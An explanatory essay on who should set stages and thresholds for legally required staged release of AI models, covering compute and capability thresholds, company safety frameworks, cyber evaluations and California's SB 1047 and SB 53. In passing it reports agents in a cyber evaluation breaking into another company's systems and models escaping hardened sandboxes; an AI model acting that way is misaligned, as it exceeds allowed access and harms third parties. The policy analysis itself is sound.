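# Who should set the stages and thresholds in a legally required staged release of AI models

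## Release stages, thresholds and the bodies that can set them

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, each to more people or with deeper access than the last. A company might give a new model to government testers, then to a few partner firms, then to anyone with an account on its website. It might finally publish the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Developers now mostly choose these steps themselves. If a law required staged release, someone would have to define the steps and the conditions a model must meet before moving from one to the next. That could be the legislature, a regulator, a standards body, a private assessor with a government licence, or the developer.

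### From GPT-2 to a gradient of access

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had built it in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It released the version with 124 million parameters immediately, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that they feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Performance tends to improve with size, so what they learned from a small model could inform the decision about releasing a larger one.

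OpenAI used the nine months to monitor online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and it signed research agreements with four institutions. Under the standard terms, a partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds. Through its monitoring, OpenAI found some talk of misuse and little sign of anybody acting on it, though Solaiman and colleagues admit they could not see what well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers were doing.

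OpenAI chose the model sizes, set the intervals between releases and judged the evidence. But it could not control other developers, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A voluntary schedule restricts only the developer that adopts it, which is one reason to want a law.

Each stage of the GPT-2 release made a different model available. More recent staged releases usually keep the same model and widen access to it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels. A fully closed system stays inside the developer's organisation, and outsiders may not know that it exists. With hosted access, people type into a model that runs on the developer's servers. Access through an API, an interface for other software, allows more research and sometimes further training of the model, while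 the developer can still track and limit use. Users of a downloadable model have the weights, and a fully open release adds the training data and every other component. The remaining level, gradual or staged release, fits less neatly with the others because it describes a move from one level of access to another.

Outsiders can audit and study an open system more easily, but it is also harder to control. A developer can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days. The step to downloadable weights therefore needs more care than the earlier ones, and a legal scheme also has to account for weights leaking before their planned release.

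A simple legal sequence might have four stages:

1. Government testers examine the model.
2. Selected partners, such as security firms or universities, use it under contract.
3. The public uses it through a service that the developer hosts and can switch off.
4. Anyone can download the weights.

Many models would never reach the last stage, because their developers do not want to release the weights publicly. A stage boundary is the legal line between one stage and the next, together with the condition for crossing it.

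### Coverage, stages and advancement

A legislature that wanted to require this sequence would have to set three things. The first is the coverage threshold, which determines which models or developers the rule applies to. The second is the list of stages, with their order and perhaps a minimum time at each. The third is the advancement criterion, the evidence or condition that lets a covered model move to the next stage.

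A hypothetical statute might apply to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. It might require 30 days with government testers before any partner gets access, and forbid public access while the model can complete a simulated attack on a company network and the developer has no adequate safeguard against that use. The computing threshold determines which models are covered, the 30 days of testing are one of the stages, and the simulated attack is the criterion for advancing. Someone could object to the computing threshold and still support the rest. The legislature could also make one of these decisions itself and delegate the others.

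*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, help decide who receives early access to a model. Auditors who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board would ease that fear. The board would help choose who tests a model, but it would not decide whether the model has passed.

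People often treat coverage and advancement as one question. After Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a 2024 bill on advanced models called SB 1047, critics of computing thresholds took up his question of whether regulation should start from the cost and computation behind a model or from its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published after the veto, argues for doing both. Computation would be used to identify the models that need testing, and the government would restrict them or not based on the test results.

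### What compute, capability and risk can each measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, a training run would need roughly 5,300 chips for ten weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely run at full speed.

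A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as completing that simulated network attack, that triggers a duty or a restriction. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, combining likelihood and severity, above which an activity counts as unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a form for a risk threshold in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Older industries have risk thresholds with specific numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

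The main advantage of compute as a measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with the cost of training. On their 2024 estimate, the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and for 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold would exclude small firms. But compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's training error, which tends to increase its capability, which in turn tends to increase risk, but none of these relationships is exact.

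They sensibly conclude that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and less final the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold can oblige a developer to notify a regulator, test the model and take some precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft, which it may drop later if the tests find nothing alarming. But Koessler and colleagues argue that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. By that reasoning, compute should not be a criterion for moving a model to the next stage of a staged release.

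Capability is more directly related to danger, and Koessler and colleagues see capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures, up to and including a pause. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so capability works poorly as a first filter. A developer may also be able to change its model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much about what the model can do. Capability tests also give little information about how many people want to misuse the model or how well prepared their targets are.

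Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three because they deal directly with harm and allow a regulator to hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. They are also the hardest to use because the risk is difficult to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know their models and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. A company that must stay below a risk threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

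Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to be used mainly to help set capability thresholds. Somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the release decision depends mainly on testing whether the model reaches it. Even then, they would let the risk estimate inform the choice but not dictate it, because the estimates are so poor.

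Different steps of this procedure may suit different bodies, because building a good test of hacking ability is a technical job, while deciding how much risk the public should bear is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", though they encourage companies to start experimenting now. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators in other fields accept an annual likelihood of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, and expertise about AI can't settle which of those numbers is right.

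### The dispute over compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to justify even regulators' current reliance on it. Better data and training methods let developers get more out of less computation. She points to Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% of its parameters. She also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that loose definitions of what to count leave loopholes.

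The comparison of small and large models is weaker evidence than it looks. Training compute depends on both the amount of data and the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests. The complaint about unexplained numbers seems stronger to me.

The complaint about unexplained numbers is harder to answer.

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and cite her for the point, but they think she misjudges what the thresholds are for. A filter can be crude if it only selects models for a closer look. Transformer adds that without any filter, a regulator would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can often be measured only after release.

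This is a good defence of using compute to decide which models are covered, provided that the filter catches the dangerous ones. Later developments have strengthened Hooker's case on that point. Developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, a possibility she had already flagged. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model below the training threshold might match models above it this way. The extra computation is hard to count because it depends on how each customer uses the model. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, arguing that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and that later enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They wrote before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived, and their advice now looks too narrow.

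A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If most of those are ordinary products by then, a regulator will spend its time on paperwork for models that nobody is worried about.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, and would combine several measures into a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable. But it would be based on a model's rank rather than its danger, so even if every new model in a given year could do serious damage, the law would cover only the highest-ranked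 ones. Somebody would still have to collect the data, choose the percentile and decide what goes into the index.

### Who could write a boundary

Each body that could set the stages and thresholds uses a different instrument. A legislature passes a statute, which binds everyone within its scope until the legislature amends it. An agency issues regulations under a power granted by statute, which is called delegated rulemaking. In the European Union, the Commission can adopt delegated acts, which amend non-essential parts of a law, but Parliament or the Council may object. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes technical standards, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding. A licensed verifier, or independent verification organization, assesses whether a developer's risk controls are adequate, and the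 law determines the effect of that assessment. A developer writes a frontier AI framework, its own policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which it can usually rewrite unless a statute or contract prevents it from doing so. In the United States, the president can also direct federal agencies by executive order.

Choosing who sets the stages and thresholds involves a trade-off between speed and authority. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, compares statutes with regulations. Agencies can usually update a definition faster than a legislature can and bring more expertise to it, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is more likely to survive a court challenge. Developers can move even faster and know their own models best. But as Solaiman points out, understanding a system's wider effects takes a range of expertise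 that one organisation rarely has. She also found in 2023 that no standards body existed to form a consensus on responsible release.

No law in force in the United States in December 2026 prescribes a full sequence of release stages. Tam reports in *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the American rules, that the congressional bills on evaluation before deployment have not become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the statutes enacted by California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and New York's takes effect only in January 2027. Federal testing before release is voluntary and gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

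The EU AI Act doesn't require staged release. According to Heim and Koessler, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. None of those duties sets the order in which different groups get access. It is harder to rule out such a law in some other country.

Governments can interrupt a release even without set stages or thresholds. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's statement that US export-control restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. The halt was not part of a list of stages, and there was no published test for moving forward.

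The existing boundaries are partial and spread across statutes, orders, bills, standards and company policies. Comparing these documents requires identifying which boundary each one sets, who set it, who can change it, and how quickly.

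## How developers set their own release stages

In 2026, developers based several of their stage boundaries on hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic each judged some of their models too good at breaking into computers to give everyone full access. OpenAI applied a written threshold, while Anthropic, according to one analysis, restricted its model without having a threshold for this kind of ability.

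### GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits how many attacks people can mount, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, and build working exploits for them across many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

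OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and treated it as High, as it had treated two earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains how the company ruled out the higher level, Critical. The model passed 14 of 15 simulated attack scenarios, where a pass meant at least one success in 16 tries. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, which ran for days, GPT-5.5 searched for flaws in real, widely used software. It found credible leads but never turned one into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI gave more weight to that failure than to the 14 passes. This seems right, since the Critical level concerns hardened systems, but the decision was OpenAI's to make.

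Before GPT-5.5 launched, nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on it. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested its hacking ability, partly on a version that refused fewer requests. The model therefore went through something close to a government stage, a partner stage and a public stage.

OpenAI then divided the public stage further, into three levels of access, which it described in the post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026). Anyone can use the default model. Security professionals who pass OpenAI's vetting join Trusted Access for Cyber and get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or test a patch. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, can preview GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which is more permissive still and comes with stronger identity checks.

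OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default model declines to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit so that a defender can check a fix. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the code against a live target.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The boundary between release stages therefore depends on which requests the model will answer for which people, and a statute that defined stages only by audience (testers, partners, the public) would not cover it. OpenAI expects to widen access as its identity checks and misuse monitoring improve, but has not published how good they must be.

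### Mythos Preview and a stage without a threshold

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, an initiative to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get the model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the initial group had nearly 50 members and that about 150 were added later, for a total of roughly 200.

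Anthropic explained the restricted release by saying that models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. But according to Anterola and colleagues, it had no rule that tied this finding to such a release. In version 2.2 of its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic listed advanced cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said that the threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it removed the category without having settled either. It kept testing for cyber ability but did not commit to any action based on the results.

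Anterola and colleagues use the two April releases to argue for a common threshold. GPT-5.5 crossed a threshold that OpenAI had published, and OpenAI added safeguards and reported the results. Mythos Preview, which scored higher on the main test they compare, would have met OpenAI's definition of High but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy.

A written threshold doesn't guarantee a narrower release, and a developer can be cautious without one. Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, gave access to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI, which had one, opened its model to the public with safeguards. But without a threshold, outsiders couldn't predict Anthropic's decision or tell what would justify moving to the next stage. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on software, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped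 eventually to let users deploy models of that class at scale. The quoted statement gave no criterion for moving to that stage.

Anthropic later widened access in two ways. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the newest Mythos model through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026. The company also sells Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos-level ability thus reached a wider public, with these safeguards, within about seven months. Apart from the export-control halt in June, Anthropic made these decisions itself.

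### Counting completed attacks

The claim that Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 is based mostly on a test called The Last Ones. AISI built the test to simulate a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model gets ten attempts, and published accounts differ on how many were completed.

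| Source | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 (first version) | not tested |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | no separate figure | 1 of 10 |
| AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Most of the disagreement comes from timing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack three times in April. Anthropic then supplied a newer version, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports finished it six times. Anterola and colleagues note the change and use the later figure. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes similar confusion about other benchmarks to there being two versions, the earlier of which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

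Anterola and colleagues attribute their figure of two successes for GPT-5.5 to OpenAI's system card, but the card on OpenAI's website gives one, and AISI's May post gives three. The fairest comparison takes both models' numbers from the same round of testing, which in May gives six successes for Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview is ahead whichever figures are used.

Ten attempts are too few to establish the size of the gap. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and about 26% to 88% for six in ten, so the two overlap heavily. The gap is smaller on AISI's expert-level tasks, which are shorter puzzles that test one skill at a time. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7%, plus or minus about 16 percentage points, when given one attempt and 90.5% when given five.

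These tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. As AISI points out, nobody defends the simulated network, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Success shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company once it is inside the network, but not that it could get past a bank's defenses.

Anterola and colleagues use these results to derive a minimum threshold for all developers. Enhanced safeguards would begin once a model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). They fix the budget because models do better with more tokens, so a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by testing with fewer tokens. Both April models would have crossed the threshold.

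They also want to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, so they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough. That may be acceptable in a tripwire, which should be sensitive, but a regulator who wanted to prevent it would have to set a minimum success rate.

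Their second proposal links the threshold to the release stage. They estimate the extra yearly harm from a model roughly as

s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

where N is the number of attacks, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from each success, with AI (1) and without it (0), added up over the different kinds of attack. The multiplier s stands for the release condition. It is 1 for public access through an API, lower for vetted users, and possibly above 1 for downloadable weights. At the level of Mythos Preview, they get about $68 billion a year for public access. To bring that below $1 billion, a restricted release would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access creates.

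These dollar figures do not belong in a law, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, as they acknowledge, including the multipliers for each release condition. They start from a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they count no benefit from defenders using the same models. The structure is useful because it makes the acceptable level of ability depend on who gets the model. It also identifies what an auditor would need to measure, such as how often an impostor passes the identity check or a user gets around a refusal, and developers hold most of that evidence.

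### Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal results, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that its framework required both steps.

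Twenty-five days later, OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploit writing, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had appeared in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

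OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it could release Astra, because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in which people tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backed up those refusals with further filters and monitoring. It planned to release the model widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then later extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

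So the Critical rating allowed release if OpenAI judged that its own safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, a standard with no numerical threshold. OpenAI also had a financial interest in that judgement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

Still, the threshold appears to have constrained OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. In a separate account of its new security standards, OpenAI reports great cost and delay to its research.

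Some of these restrictions applied before anyone outside the company had access to the model. A misaligned system with Astra's skills could cause damage from inside OpenAI's network, so the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Legally required stages that began with government testers would start too late to cover this danger.

### How much the frameworks commit developers to

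OpenAI's framework is more specific than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

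No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep discretion over major steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly. The criteria are also demanding for a young field, and they come from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the scorers. But these objections don't explain the gap between the median and 54%, because at least one developer had already made each of the stronger commitments.

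Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, a research non-profit, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting deployment in nine. But the thresholds measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore be rated High at OpenAI and fall below Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies applied their policies correctly.

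Outsiders often lack the information to check how a company applied its threshold. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and assessed some new companies, which may explain part of the fall. Developers tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to reproduce the work. Only some let outsiders test a model before release.

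### Who can loosen the rule

Developers have the best claim to set stages when the evidence changes quickly. They have the model before anyone else and can test it during training. AISI's results for Mythos Preview doubled between two versions of the same model, so a regulator who set the model's stage using the April result would soon have been relying on an outdated one. OpenAI acted on Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. It can also adjust what a model will do for a particular group of users, much more precisely than a statute could.

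The same freedom lets a developer relax its rules, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the RSP is the clearest case. Removing the cyber category was a modest change, since version 2.2 had only promised to work out a threshold, and Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview two months later without a cyber threshold. The change to its pausing commitment was more serious. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

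Anthropic's reasoning about competitors deserves consideration. In a 2026 document that Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If one company stops and its rivals continue, the world may gain little safety, and the company that cared most about safety loses influence. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about its own framework, and OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it judges how much risk a release would add. But if a company can't keep a strict rule because its competitors have none, the remedy is a rule that binds them all, which no single developer can set.

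A developer can also change what a threshold means without deleting it. The RSP has a biological threshold for models that would significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading, its new model Claude Opus 4.7 and many existing models already gave such help. It decided that the literal reading did not capture the risk it was concerned about, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right that it had worded the threshold badly, but if someone else had set the rule, it would have had to persuade them before acting on that view.

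Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments between versions without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them. State law helps only partly. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but Anterola and colleagues observe that it can't penalise one for missing a standard common to all developers.

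The need for speed justifies only part of this freedom. When a test reveals a new danger, a delay of months could be harmful, so a developer should be able to tighten its rules overnight. Loosening a rule is rarely as urgent for anyone except the developer, whose product or training run is held up by the rule.

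## California and New York laws on frontier developers

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have denied developers the final decision on whether to release a model. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and would have let a state agency adjust which models the law covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, under which developers write their own risk thresholds and only the Legislature can change the coverage threshold. New York also narrowed its RAISE Act, removing the ban on risky releases before the law took effect.

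### From a capability test to a cost floor

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces the two tests for which models were covered by the version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test was meant to keep the law current as training methods improved.

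A model trained in 2027 with 3 × 10^25 operations would be well under the compute threshold, but the second test would cover it if better methods let it match the scores of a 2024 model trained with 10^26. Each improvement in efficiency would let a smaller training run reach the fixed 2024 standard, so the law would have covered more models every year, including cheap ones from small firms.

Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that by 3 July a cost condition had replaced the capability test. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer would calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25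 operations and $10 million applied to new models made by fine-tuning a covered model.

Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that the price halves every two years. Training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2028 would then cost $75 million. The May text would have covered this model based on compute alone, but the final text would have exempted it even though it used three times the compute threshold. As computing got cheaper, the final text would have exempted models trained with even more compute.

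The Institute for Law and AI thought the cost floor would make no difference at first, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million. If such a run cost about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the floor would have excluded some models from the beginning.

The final bill also delegated part of the definition to the state's Government Operations Agency, which would set the compute threshold from 2027 and revise it every year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve each change. The governor would appoint five members, including an AI safety expert and someone from the AI industry, and legislative leaders would appoint the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. If the agency missed its deadline, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until it acted.

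But the agency could not change the cost floor, as Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, pointed out. The statute set it at $100 million, to rise only with inflation. Because computing prices were falling, a training run below 10^26 operations would soon cost less than that, so lowering the compute threshold would have covered few or no additional models. The agency could have raised the compute threshold to cover fewer models, but it couldn't have done much about small models that turned out to be dangerous.

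### The ban on release and the veto

SB 1047 came closer than any later state law to setting a legal boundary between stages. A developer could train and test a covered model freely, but had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" before using it for anything else or offering it to the public. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

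The developer would have been the first to judge what was "unreasonable", because the California Legislature did not define the word with a number or a test score. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, considering the quality of its safety protocol and testing and how they compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Courts would therefore have developed the advancement criterion case by case. This would have been slow, and the largest fines would have applied only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. But a developer could not have satisfied the law merely by following its own weak protocol.

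In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them.

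The governor's objection about smaller models was a fair criticism of the final text. It would have been much weaker against the May version, which covered small models that performed like large ones. The Assembly's changes in response to critics who feared for innovation made the bill more vulnerable to this objection. The governor's point about high-risk settings is less convincing for this bill, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not its developer intended it for a sensitive use.

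### Four kinds of threshold

Newsom asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should proceed. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which has a chapter on thresholds. It sorts them into four groups, each with a counterpart in an older field of regulation:

- Thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees. US workplace safety rules partly exempt firms with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs.
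- Thresholds based on cost, including training compute. The US Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that could emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
- Thresholds based on the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws. Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead.
- Thresholds based on impact, such as the number of users. The EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

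Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the rule's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt small businesses, while one meant to prevent misuse should be based on how models perform on tests of the dangerous ability. Practical limits also matter. For instance, a rule about how to handle training data can't depend on test scores or user numbers, because nobody has those until later. It also matters whether outsiders can check the measurement. They cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to "widespread null compliance".

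They are wary of general measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, built a highly influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic are small by some conventional measures. A headcount threshold could also cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. They would not rely on compute alone and, like Heim and Koessler, see it mainly as a first filter. They find test results and real-world impact more promising for safety policy, but there is still no agreement on which tests to trust.

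Bommasani and colleagues want any legislature that sets a threshold to provide a way of changing both the number and the measure it is based on. They do not specify which body should have this power, and they take no position on any particular bill. SB 1047 would have met only part of this demand, because the agency could have changed the compute figure but could not have replaced compute with another measure.

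### SB 53 and the power to change its definitions

SB 53 was meant to put these recommendations into practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators. It follows the recommendations on thresholds only in part. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, which closes the gap that Heim and Koessler's narrower count would leave. A developer that crosses this threshold must publish a basic report on each model it deploys and must report serious incidents.

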